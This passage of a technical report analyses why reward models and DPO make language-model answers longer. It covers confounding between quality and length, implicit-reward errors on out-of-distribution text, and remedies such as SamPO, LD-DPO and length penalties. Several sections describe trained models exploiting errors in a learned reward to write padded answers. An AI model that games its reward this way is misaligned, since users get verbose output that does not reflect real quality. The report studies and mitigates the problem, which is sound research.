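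Accuracy on ordinary held-out labels barely changed. If the reward models had overestimated how well length predicts the labels, correcting that error should have made them noticeably more accurate. Instead, accuracy fell on pairs where the longer answer was preferred and rose on pairs where the shorter one was; in the *ODIN* experiments, it went from 86.8% to 82.4% on the first group and from 39.3% to 45.4% on the second. Length did help predict those labels, as it does in the invented case with a noisy reading of quality.

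These accuracies also imply how often each reward model scored the longer answer higher. In the *ODIN* data, labellers chose the longer answer 66% of the time, while the original reward model scored it higher about 78% of the time and the corrected one about 73%. For Zhao and colleagues' Qwen model, the figures were 58%, 65% and 57%. The comparison overstates the problem, though, because if labellers had a 55% chance of preferring the longer answer on every pair, a perfect reward model would score it higher every time. A proper test would compare the model's predicted probabilities with labellers' choices at each length difference.

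The results from Li and colleagues are harder to interpret. In their training data, preferred answers were shorter on average than rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, counting the prompt), yet the ordinary reward model's scores correlated with length. They conclude that the Bradley-Terry loss is prone to picking up simple patterns, but "shorter is better" is equally simple and would have fit the averages better. The preference for length might have come from the language model they started with. Pooling scores across prompts, a problem described earlier, might also account for part of the correlation.

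Most of these methods aim for a reward that is uncorrelated with length. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) sets out a different goal, that changing the length alone, as padding does, should not change the reward. If good answers tend to be long, a perfect reward would meet this goal and still correlate with length, so forcing the correlation to zero would undervalue good long answers.

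Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Bu and colleagues (2025) in which two corrections for length bias, balancing the data and using two outputs, each lowered overall accuracy. Both also more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where labellers favoured the longer answer. A correction can also push the reward towards a different spurious feature, as a later section explains. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model favoured wordier correct answers to maths questions, but that state-of-the-art ones can overcorrect and penalise them. Current reward models may therefore not share the bias towards length found in 2023.

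### Sampling error and confounding

More data would solve part of this problem. Suppose labellers are indifferent between long and short answers of equal quality, and a developer estimates their preference from 100 comparisons. The typical error is 5 percentage points, so the estimate could easily be 55%. As in the earlier example, that estimate would raise the share of long answers from 50% to 88% at $\beta = 0.1$. With 10,000 comparisons, the typical error is half a point, which would raise the share only to 55%.

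Sampling error of this kind is as likely to favour short answers as long ones. It could explain why one model became wordy and another terse, but not why lengthening is so common. (The exception, described earlier, is random error that varies more among long responses.)

Confounding is different because it doesn't shrink with more data of the same kind. Suppose every training pair compares a good long answer with a bad short one, and labellers choose the good long one 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. Quality and length always change together, so we can't tell from the labels how much of the gap comes from each. The table gives three rewards that fit the labels equally well. The last column assumes that $\beta = 0.5$ and that the starting model writes good and bad answers of both lengths equally often.

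| What the reward values | Good short answer | Bad long answer | Long answers in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Both equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% |
| Length only | 0 | 1 | 88% |

All three rewards give a bad short answer 0 and a good long one 1, so they make the same prediction for every training pair. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) makes the general point that limited preference data can't distinguish the true reward from incorrect alternatives, but here even unlimited data of this kind wouldn't be enough.

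Real data are rarely so extreme. If quality and length are imperfectly correlated and the reward model measures both exactly, more data will eventually separate their effects. In a linear regression, the amount needed for a given precision grows in proportion to $1/(1-\rho^2)$, so a correlation of 0.9 requires about 5 times as much data as no correlation, and 0.99 requires about 50 times as much. But if the reward model measures quality with error, more data only brings its weights closer to the wrong values. In the first invented case, with an error variance of 1, the weight on length would settle at 0.29. Measuring quality more accurately would lower that weight.

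Extra assumptions can supply information that the comparisons lack. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove that the factors behind genuine preferences are identifiable from data under an assumed model of how genuine and spurious factors together produce the text. This doesn't conflict with the table above, because the proof holds only if that model is right.

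Different data can also break the link. Comparisons between a good short answer and a bad long one would separate the three rewards, and so would ties, meaning pairs of equally good answers that differ in length. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes earlier work that traces reliance on a spurious feature to the data's average bias towards that feature and to the feature's correlation with the qualities that matter. Training on ties reduced that reliance overall. *Selective Tie Learning* extends this by choosing the ties expected to have the most influence.

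Cai and colleagues' experiments show that new data can introduce new confounding. When they added only the pairs built from preferred responses, the prompt with a length limit always ranked below the one without, so the reward model learned to give lower scores whenever a limit was present, even if the response met it. Adding the pairs built from rejected responses, in which the prompt with a limit always ranked higher, removed that shortcut.

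## Why DPO overshoots the lengths in its training data

DPO trains a model on a fixed set of responses, yet the model's answers can be much longer than those responses. Park and colleagues gave the first detailed account of this in 2024. They trained Pythia 2.8B on two sets of human comparisons, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH) and Reddit summaries (TL;DR).

### Twice the length of the preferred answers

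In both collections, people preferred slightly longer answers.

| Tokens | HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answers, mean (median) | 79.6 (57) | 37.9 (36) |
| Rejected answers, mean (median) | 75.7 (51) | 35.2 (34) |
| Standard deviation, preferred answers | 74.0 | 13.9 |

Park and colleagues trained models with $\beta$ set to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and sampled 256 answers from each. The DPO models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and smaller values of $\beta$ gave longer answers. Most of the growth came early in training. On HH with $\beta = 0.1$, answers were almost twice as long as the starting model's within the first tenth of an epoch. The win rate against the preferred answers in the data, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at about the same point, but length and KL divergence kept rising through two epochs.

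Singhal and colleagues also ran DPO on the three data sets that they had used for PPO.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens, answers in the data | 169 | 236 | 45 |
| Mean tokens, starting model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean tokens, after DPO | 164 | 248 | 68 |
| Mean tokens, after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Accuracy of the separate reward model | 62% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy of DPO's implicit reward | 57% | 62% | 78% |

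DPO lengthened answers on all three datasets, but by less than PPO did. On WebGPT, the starting model's answers were much shorter than those in the data, and DPO lengthened them to roughly match. On Stack, the 256-token limit may hide further growth. Overshooting is therefore common but not universal, and it helps to know how much of it the objective alone would produce.

### How far perfect optimisation would go

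A model that fitted the labels perfectly would not generally stop at the lengths people chose. Suppose both responses in each pair come from the starting model and preferences are fairly weak. The chance that response 1 beats response 2, minus the chance that it loses, is then about $(r_1 - r_2)/2$. The average amount by which winners are longer than losers is

$$\mathbb{E}[L_w - L_l] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(L_1 - L_2)(r_1 - r_2)\big] = \text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(L, r)$$

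When the penalty is heavy, the target's length growth is about $\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(L, r)/\beta$, as shown earlier. Combining the two gives a simple estimate:

$$\text{length growth} \approx \frac{\mathbb{E}[L_w - L_l]}{\beta}$$

| Estimated growth in tokens | Winner minus loser | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 3.9 | 8 | 39 | 78 |
| TL;DR | 2.7 | 5 | 27 | 54 |

By this estimate, perfect optimisation at $\beta = 0.05$ would roughly double the length of HH answers. A large increase in length therefore isn't necessarily excess, even when preferred and rejected answers differ only slightly in length.

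The estimate is rough because other models wrote the HH answers, the approximation is poor when $\beta$ is small, and the estimate assumes that labellers still prefer longer answers beyond the lengths they saw. Even so, it is lower than the growth observed at $\beta = 0.1$, where answers nearly doubled in length and then grew further. If the starting model's answers were about as long as those in the data, the near-doubling alone added around 75 tokens, compared with an estimate of 39. Amplification of a real preference might therefore account for half of the early growth, leaving much of the increase unexplained.

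### Responses that never appear in a comparison

The DPO loss on a pair depends on the ratio between the model's probabilities for the two responses. If training halves both probabilities, the loss stays the same, and the freed probability must go to other responses. If those responses appear in no comparison, the shift doesn't affect the loss.

Zhang and Ranganath give a counterexample with three responses. Labellers prefer A to B and would strongly prefer either to C. The training pairs all come from the starting model, which writes A more often than B and never writes C, so nobody labels C. A trained model can rank A above B, lower the loss, and still write C most of the time.

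As an invented example of the effect on length, suppose the three responses have 80, 76 and 300 tokens, labellers choose A over B 70% of the time, and $\beta = 1$.

| | A | B | C | DPO loss | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.693 | 78 tokens |
| Target distribution | 78% | 22% | 0% | 0.611 | 79 tokens |
| Another model with minimal loss | 7% | 2% | 91% | 0.611 | 280 tokens |

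The last two models have the same loss because both make A 3.5 times as likely as B, the ratio that fits the labels. More labels comparing A and B would not distinguish the two models. RLHF's penalty would rule out C because the starting model never writes it. Sampling new pairs during training would also expose C once the model began to write it.

### Length and the implicit reward

Park and colleagues looked for this problem by computing the implicit reward of the labelled answers in the data and of answers the trained models wrote. The reward had little or no correlation with length on the labelled answers, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the models' own answers, a range that includes models trained with a length penalty. They conclude that DPO lengthens answers by exploiting errors in its implicit reward on text outside its training data, much as RLHF exploits a reward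 model's errors on new text.

Part of this argument is true by definition. Any model is the exact target distribution of its own implicit reward, so that reward can always account for the length of a DPO model's responses. In this report, all of DPO's excess length counts as estimation error, whether it comes from too few labels, missing responses or unfinished training.

The correlation between implicit reward and length could also be a by-product of other changes. A response's implicit reward is the sum of its tokens' contributions, and on text that the trained model writes, the expected contribution at each position can't be negative. Suppose training changes the model's style, and this adds 0.05 per token to the log ratio. At $\beta = 0.1$, a 50-token answer would score 0.25 and a 200-token answer 1.0, even if the change had nothing to do with length. On text from the starting model,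 the expected contribution at each position is zero or negative, so the pattern would disappear or reverse.

If the labellers' reward were unrelated to length, the implicit reward at the exact optimum would be unrelated to length too. A correlation of this size therefore means that either the labellers' reward rises with length or the model has not reached the optimum. It does not show that the answers grew longer because the model learned to prefer length.

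### From a slight preference to very long answers

Missing comparisons let DPO move probability to responses outside its training data, but they don't explain why it favors long ones. It probably does so because the network extends a pattern from the lengths in that data to longer ones.

Consider an extreme, invented model in which training can change only the chance $s$ of stopping after each token. It starts at $s_0 = 1/75$, so answers average 75 tokens. The difference in implicit reward between two answers is then

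$$\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l) = \beta\,(\ell_w - \ell_l)\,\ln\frac{1-s}{1-s_0}$$

where $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ are their lengths. This reward is a straight line in length, whatever labellers think. Suppose every training pair compares a 50-token answer with a 90-token one, and the longer wins 55% of the time. Suppose also that the labellers' true reward rises steadily up to 100 tokens and is flat after that. The labels contain no sign of the flat part.

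| Mean length | True target | Model fitted by DPO |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 97 tokens | 296 tokens |
| β = 0.1 | 148 tokens | no limit |

At $\beta = 0.5$, about 200 of the fitted model's tokens are excess length. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best-fitting model never stops generating. If the reward keeps rising at this rate, it grows faster with length than the starting model's probabilities shrink, so the normalising sum $Z$ is infinite. Malladi (2024) points out in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning* that DPO's derivation does not account for this possibility. The sum is guaranteed to be finite only if something bounds response length or makes the reward fall with length.

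The same model also overshoots much more when longer answers are preferred than when shorter ones are, even though nothing in the objective favours length. If the shorter answer had won 55% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$, the average would have fallen by 32 tokens, from 75 to 43. An equally strong preference for longer answers adds about 220 tokens, because answers can't shrink below one token but can grow almost indefinitely.

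Real networks can learn much more complicated functions of length, but they can't learn where length stops helping if no comparison contains answers that long. The trained models in the HH and TL;DR experiments wrote answers well outside the range of lengths in the data, where there were no labels to correct them. The large fall in the probability of ending a response, described earlier, also fits this account.

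### One label per pair

A second problem is that most preference data sets contain only one label per pair. If 60% of labellers prefer A to B, but the only one who sees the pair chooses A, the observed preference is 100%. As with unanimous labellers, the loss then keeps falling as the reward gap grows, from 0.313 at a gap of 1 to 0.0067 at 5 and about 0.00005 at 10. Three labels per pair would not fully solve this, because three labellers with a 60% preference would still all agree 28% of the time.

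*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) attributes the underlying argument to Azar and colleagues (2023). When a pair has only one label, the best fit is an infinite difference in reward, so the target gives the rejected response zero probability at any finite penalty $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a true 60% preference changes the odds only by the factor of 58 calculated earlier, but a single label sets no limit on the change. With a larger $\beta$, each unit of reward requires a smaller change in probability, so training moves more slowly toward the same target.

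Fisch and colleagues prove a stronger version for data in which no response appears in more than one pair and a model that can adjust each response's probability separately. The loss reaches its lowest value whenever the rejected responses' probabilities approach zero and the preferred responses keep some probability, however small. The best-fitting models therefore include ones that almost never write a preferred response and put nearly all their probability on text outside the data. Fisch and colleagues note that a 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues similarly shows that the DPO loss has minima that give probability to outputs absent from the training data.

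They also analyse a simple model that ignores word order. When the two responses in a pair have equal length, DPO moves probability from the preferred response towards sequences that repeat whichever token is most over-represented in it. This illustrates how training can make a preferred response less likely, though the model doesn't predict longer answers.

These results show that most of the conditions under which DPO reaches the target distribution don't hold. The observed preferences don't correspond to finite rewards, each pair has too few labels, and the comparisons don't link the responses to one another.

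It is less clear how much unbounded rewards matter in practice. A network shares its parameters across all pairs, so disagreement between labels on similar pairs keeps many reward gaps finite. Developers also stop training long before the loss reaches zero. The timing of the length growth on HH is especially hard to reconcile with unbounded rewards. Answers nearly doubled in length in the first tenth of the first epoch, when the model had seen no pair more than once and could hardly have memorised individual labels. A better explanation for this early growth is that the model extended a general pattern. Unbounded rewards could matter more later, when length and divergence kept increasing without any gain in win rate.

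### Training on scores instead of labels

If hard labels are part of the problem, replacing them with finite scores should help. Fisch and colleagues do this with reward-model distillation. They first train a separate reward model, then train the language model so that the difference in implicit reward between two responses matches the difference in the reward model's scores. The loss is the squared error:

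$$\Big(r(y_1) - r(y_2) - \big[\hat r_\theta(y_1) - \hat r_\theta(y_2)\big]\Big)^2$$

The best gap is finite because the scores are finite. If the training pairs cover every possible response, the optimum is the same as RLHF's.

The test of distillation under biased labels used TL;DR data relabeled by a reward model. Each training set had 30,000 pairs, and the share won by the longer summary ranged from 20% to 80% across sets. The same reward model scored the trained models. When the longer summary won half the time or less, all the distillation methods beat DPO, and the best one used five reward models trained with different length biases. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, distillation from one reward model did best. On a helpfulness data set without added bias, distillation won 65.6% of comparisons with the starting model and DPO won 64.2%.

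Distillation used the same responses as DPO, so its advantage can't come from better coverage. That advantage supports the view that hard labels do some harm. But it is an advantage in quality scores from a judge that itself favours longer summaries, and the scores don't show whether distillation produced shorter ones. Matrenok and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, is more direct evidence on length. There, REBEL, which uses essentially the same squared loss as distillation, avoided the strong length bias that DPO showed.

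### A price for each token

Length-regularised DPO deals with length explicitly. Park and colleagues subtract a cost $\alpha$ for each token from the reward in the RLHF objective. With $|y|$ for the number of tokens in $y$, the target becomes

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{(r(y) - \alpha|y|)/\beta}$$

Solving for the reward adds $\alpha|y|$ to the expression used to derive DPO, and $Z$ cancels as before. The loss for one pair is

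$$-\ln\sigma\Big(\hat r_\theta(y_w) - \hat r_\theta(y_l) + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\Big)$$

The added term changes each pair's weight in the update. In ordinary DPO, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a pair starts at 0.38 if the winner is 50 tokens longer than the loser, and at 0.62 if it is 50 tokens shorter.

The penalty kept average lengths only slightly above the starting model's. At the same $\beta$, the win rate rose a little on HH and fell a little on TL;DR, and neither change was statistically significant. Penalised models trained with a small $\beta$ wrote answers about as long as those of ordinary DPO at $\beta = 0.5$, but their win rates were nearly 20% higher on HH and 15% higher on TL;DR. After two epochs on HH, the penalised model had a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, with answers about half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

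The penalty's success doesn't show why the answers had grown longer, because the penalty changes the target and would shorten them whatever the cause. As with the corrections to reward models, the win rates are more informative. Removing the extra text barely lowered the penalised models' win rates, even with GPT-4 as the judge, so most of it was probably of little use.

The slight growth in length that remained under the penalty may be the best evidence of estimation error. A penalty of $\alpha = 0.01$ per token should make the target shorter than the starting model unless the labellers' own reward rises by at least 0.01 per token. By the approximation used earlier, the 3.9-token difference in HH implies a reward that steep only if the lengths of answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation below about 20 tokens, and the standard deviation across the whole data set is 74. For TL;DR,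 with a penalty of 0.05, the standard deviation would have to be below about 7, and across the data set it is about 14. The penalised models should therefore probably have written less than the starting model, but they wrote more. This inference is tentative because the paper gives different values of $\alpha$ in different places.

The implicit rewards are consistent with the same explanation. With a strong penalty, the reward fell with length on the labelled answers but still rose with length on answers the models generated. A check on the training data alone would have suggested that the penalty had overcorrected. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed evaluation set can show that such a correction worked, because the same corrected reward can succeed with one starting model and fail with another.

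### Learning the length preference from the labels

Much of this evidence comes from one small model and two old data sets. In a more recent test, *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) trained Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion on MultiPref, which has 30,847 judgments by 227 identified annotators. Their method, bias-adjusted DPO, adds a term to the loss much as length-regularised DPO does, but learns the size of the term from the labels. The term applies when one response has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. Its size can be the same for all annotators or vary by annotator, and the two versions gave similar results.

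The table also gives a "held-out gap", which is the implicit reward's accuracy on new pairs that differ in length by this definition, minus its accuracy on other pairs. A positive gap suggests that the model relies on length to predict the labels.

| | Qwen, mean tokens | Qwen, held-out gap | Llama, mean tokens | Llama, held-out gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 |
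| Bias-adjusted DPO, one shared term | 341 | 0.019 | 344 | 0.034 |
| Length-regularised DPO, α = 0.005 | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 |

The starting models had learned to imitate the responses most annotators preferred, so DPO probably made their answers longer than the ones people chose, as it had in 2024. Bias-adjusted DPO removed about half the growth in length without increasing the KL divergence. Length-regularised DPO removed more, but its negative gap suggests it had begun to favour short answers. With the penalty at 0.02, a value Ferrara and colleagues take from earlier work, answers collapsed to 138 tokens.

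With the learned term, Qwen's implicit reward barely depended on length on held-out pairs, yet its answers still grew by about 50 tokens. This resembles the earlier finding, in which the reward looked neutral on the data while outputs lengthened. But the remaining growth need not be an error, since good answers may simply be longer, and a term that responds only to large differences in length could miss part of the preference.

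Ferrara and colleagues also prove that votes can show whether one annotator favours length more than another, but not how much of the annotators' shared preference for length reflects the true reward. If every annotator's bias towards long answers increased by the same amount, and the true reward for long answers fell by that amount, every predicted vote would stay the same. By convention, the method's default is to treat the shared preference as bias and keep the starting model's balance between long and short answers.

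The same experiments suggest that the strength of a preference in the labels doesn't determine how much DPO changes the model's answers. Annotators favoured Markdown formatting about as strongly as length, with log odds of 0.98 and 0.99. DPO made Qwen's answers a third longer but raised the share with Markdown only from 58% to 62%, which is within the variation between runs. If formatting alone added 0.98 to the reward, the target share would have been 79% even at $\beta = 1$. Yet when the researchers planted preferences of about the same strength for certain names in a signature, DPO raised the share of answers signed with those names from about 50% to at least 96%. The size of a shift seems to depend heavily on how easily the network can make it, and to write longer answers, the network mainly has to stop less often.

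## Whether length terms inside the loss functions cause the bias

The number of tokens in a response affects every DPO training step, even though the loss has no separate length term. Several papers argue that this effect makes answers longer regardless of what the labels contain. If they are right, better data would not fully solve the problem.

### The case against DPO's sum over tokens

The log probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the implicit reward is a sum too:

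$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose a winner has 200 tokens, its loser has 100, and training has raised the log probability of every token in both by 0.02. At $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards are 0.4 and 0.2. The learned classifier therefore gives the longer response a 55% chance of winning, even though the log probability of each token rose by the same amount. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* describes such a reward as overestimated when the winner is longer and underestimated when it is shorter.

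The gradient, which determines how each step changes the network, also contains sums over tokens. Writing $\Delta$ for the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's, the gradient for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

A longer response adds more terms to the bracket, so it can move the network further. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* makes this argument and concludes that the gradient encourages verbosity if winners are systematically longer. However, its formula omits the factor $\sigma(-\Delta)$, which shrinks as the winner's lead grows. Overestimating the winner's reward therefore reduces the pair's influence on training, so any extra influence of long winners has to come from the bracket.

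Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, argue for the same conclusion by differentiating the loss with respect to the probabilities of the two responses:

$$\left|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_w)}\right| \Big/ \left|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_l)}\right| = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_\theta(y_w)}$$

Long responses usually have lower probabilities, which makes the loss more sensitive to the probability of the longer response. Liu and colleagues infer that training mainly raises the winner's probability when the winner is longer, and mainly lowers the loser's when the loser is longer. Lowering the loser's probability need not make the short winner more likely, so on their account the two cases don't cancel, and answers get longer.

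The weak step is taking derivatives with respect to the responses' probabilities. If every token had a probability of 0.5, a 200-token winner would be about $10^{30}$ times less likely than a 100-token loser, and the formula would imply that training almost ignores the loser. But training adjusts the network's parameters, which act on each token's log probability. The derivatives with respect to the log probabilities of the winner and loser are $-\beta\sigma(-\Delta)$ and $+\beta\sigma(-\Delta)$, which are equal in size at any length. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* also states that the loser's derivative is larger when the winner is more probable, but it uses log probabilities, and the statement is false for those.

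### SamPO: comparing equal numbers of tokens

*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* proposes SamPO, which removes the difference in token counts. For each pair, SamPO randomly picks as many tokens from the longer response as the shorter one contains, and adds up only the log ratios of those tokens to get the longer response's implicit reward. In the example above, both implicit rewards would be 0.2, so the gap would be zero.

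The researchers tested DPO's dependence on length by splitting UltraFeedback, a set of 61,000 labelled pairs of responses. In one subset of 27,000 pairs, the preferred response was always the longer one. In another subset, it was always the shorter one. They trained a 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model on each subset. The table gives each trained model's average score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, knowledge and instruction following. Before this training, the model scored 49.7.

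| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| All | 52.0 | 52.8 |
| Winner always longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Winner always shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |

When the preferred answer was always the shorter one, DPO reduced the instruction-following benchmark score from 37 to 6, while SamPO kept it at 34. This is good evidence that DPO's loss reacts strongly to length when length predicts every label. It is weaker evidence that the loss favours long answers, because a model that learned "shorter is better" from this subset would have fitted its labels correctly. The scores also don't show whether the DPO model wrote too little or failed in some other way.

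In the main experiments, which used complete data sets, SamPO usually shortened answers.

| | Tokens before | Tokens, DPO | Tokens, SamPO | Win rate, DPO → SamPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 13B | 262 | 372 | 339 | 15.0% → 17.6% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 421 | 422 | 375 | 23.2% → 32.0% |
| Pythia 2.8B, HH | – | 250 | 113 | 74.5% → 82.8% |
| Pythia 2.8B, TL;DR | – | 54 | 70 | 61.0% → 65.7% |

The first two win rates are length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, and the others are against the starting model, with GPT-4 as the judge. Human annotators also rated answers from a much larger 72-billion-parameter model and found 78% acceptable after SamPO, 72% after DPO and 70% before either.

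SamPO therefore seems to improve training, but not only through its effect on length. On TL;DR, it raised the win rate while making summaries longer. On Tulu 2, it removed only 33 of the 110 tokens DPO had added, so unequal token counts can't easily explain most of the growth.

### LD-DPO: discounting the extra tokens

Liu and colleagues keep the tokens that SamPO would discard, but give some of them less weight. Their method, LD-DPO, splits the longer response where the shorter one ends. Tokens before the split count in full, and each later token's log probability is multiplied by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives ordinary DPO, and $\alpha = 0$ ignores the later tokens. In the example, $\alpha = 0.5$ would give the longer response an implicit reward of 0.3, halving the gap from 0.2 to 0.1.

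The experiment used six models trained on UltraFeedback. Three were base models that had previously been trained only on example answers, and three were finished chat models. The table gives each model's average response length in tokens on AlpacaEval 2.0 and its length-controlled win rate.

| | Before | DPO | LD-DPO | Win rate, DPO → LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, base | 220 | 266 | 208 | 6.7% → 10.4% |
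| Llama 2 13B, chat | 452 | 487 | 449 | 25.5% → 28.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 167 | 235 | 144 | 12.6% → 16.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 326 | 393 | 308 | 40.2% → 44.0% |
| Qwen2 7B, base | 173 | 204 | 155 | 10.2% → 12.1% |
| Qwen2 7B, chat | 373 | 437 | 356 | 35.6% → 40.9% |

DPO lengthened the answers of all six models, while LD-DPO made them shorter than before training and better by this measure. As with length-regularised DPO, this result doesn't show why DPO lengthened the answers, but the higher win rates suggest that the text DPO added was of little use.

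Some of the extra tokens carried useful information about preferences. The best values of $\alpha$ for the chat models were 0.3 for Llama 2, 0.5 for Llama 3 and 0.6 for Qwen2, and scores fell as $\alpha$ approached 0. Liu and colleagues suggest that stronger models are less sensitive to length and learn more from the additional text, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

One of their own tests is hard to reconcile with their explanation. When they applied the discount only to winners, Llama 3's answers shortened from 393 tokens to 352, which fits the idea that long winners cause the growth. But applying it only to losers shortened them just as much, to 351. If training against long losers holds length down, discounting the losers should have made answers longer.

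### Why a sum over tokens need not grow with length

The argument from token counts relies on log ratios being mostly positive. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes the log ratio as tending to increase with length, and the technical report *Limite 1B* (November 2026) describes the gap in summed rewards as growing with the number of tokens. But a token's log ratio is positive only if training has made that token more likely. A 400-token response with 200 log ratios of +0.02 and 200 of −0.02 has an implicit reward of zero.

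As noted earlier, long responses in text from the starting model would, if anything, tend to have lower implicit rewards, but the spread of those rewards tends to grow with length. If the tokens' log ratios were independent and averaged zero, the typical size of their sum would grow with the square root of the number of tokens. The implicit rewards of long responses can therefore be noisier without being higher on average.

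Using the starting model as a reference in the log ratio also affects the dependence on length. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) measured the correlation between response length and average log probability per token on held-out data. It was 0.82 for a model trained on summed log probabilities without a reference model, and 0.59 for DPO. They conclude that comparing each response with the reference partly counteracts the dependence on length. They also warn that this correlation is a poor predictor of how long a model's answers will be, because their DPO models' answers were about as long as those of models trained with a length-normalised loss, and sometimes slightly shorter.

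DPO does not consistently lengthen the same model's answers, as would be expected if its sum over tokens drove length growth. Three groups trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO and measured the length of its answers on AlpacaEval 2.0. Length stayed the same in the SamPO experiments, grew by 21% in those of Liu and colleagues, and shrank by 3% in those of Meng and colleagues, who had sampled their training pairs from the model itself. All three used the same sum, so the differences must come from the data, the training settings or the evaluation.

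### Where in a response DPO makes its changes

If DPO changed every token by a similar amount, a response twice as long would have an implicit reward about twice as far from zero. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) found that the changes are concentrated near the start of the response. The KL divergence between the predictions of a Llama 3 model trained with iterative DPO and those of its starting model was high for the first tokens and much lower for later ones.

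They also trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on responses they had cut short. Before this training, the model had a length-controlled win rate of 21.5%.

| Share of each response kept | 100% | 50% | 40% | 33% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate | 24.9% | 25.2% | 24.9% | 23.5% | 21.1% |

The second half of each response added nothing measurable to quality. If, hypothetically, log ratios start at 0.3 and shrink by 2% with each token, their sum is 13.0 over 100 tokens and 14.7 over 200, so doubling the length adds only 13%. This also weakens the earlier explanation that implicit reward rises with length on a model's own answers because a change in style adds a little to every token.

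This evidence is limited because small log ratios can still add up over several hundred tokens, and because Qi and colleagues measured the divergence on generated text, where the implicit rewards may behave differently than on the training pairs. Cutting every response to the same fraction of its length also keeps the longer one longer, so their models could still have learned a preference for length.

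### Why the gradient vanishes at the target

However unequal two responses are in length, DPO's expected gradient is zero at the target distribution. Take any pair of responses, and let $p$ be the true probability that labellers prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ and $q$ the learned probability. The expected loss on this pair is $-p \ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$. Differentiating it gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\ell_{\text{DPO}}] = \beta\,(q - p)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)\big]$$

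Length affects only the bracket. At the target distribution, $q = p$ for every pair, so the gradient is zero whatever the bracket contains.

When the classifier's prediction differs from the labellers' preference rate, the bracket strengthens updates in both directions. If labellers prefer a long answer 55% of the time and the model's classifier predicts 50%, training raises the long answer's implicit reward relative to the short one's. If the classifier predicts 65%, training lowers it, and the long answer's many tokens strengthen that correction too. The informal argument covers only pairs in which the longer response wins. It leaves out the other 45%, which lower the longer response's relative reward.

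The sum over tokens can still matter in real training, which stops early and uses finite data. Pairs with large differences in length may change the network fastest, so a model could learn about length before subtler qualities. That would fit the rapid early growth that Park and colleagues observed. But answers kept getting longer with further training, which should have reversed the growth if it were only a temporary overshoot of the target.

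The sum more plausibly affects generalisation. Each pair has one label and many responses appear in no comparison, so many models fit the training data about equally well. The gradient influences which of them training finds. Changing how the loss counts tokens could therefore change answer lengths a great deal, as SamPO and LD-DPO do, even though the original loss has no bias towards length at its ideal optimum.

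### Length normalisation changes the target

A more common remedy is to divide by the number of tokens. Length-normalised DPO uses the average log ratio instead of the sum:

$$\hat r_{\text{norm}}(x,y) = \frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y)}{|y|}$$

*Limite 1B* uses this method with $\beta = 5$. SimPO, from Meng and colleagues, also divides by length but removes the reference model, so its reward is $\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. SimPO also requires the winner's reward to exceed the loser's by a fixed margin.

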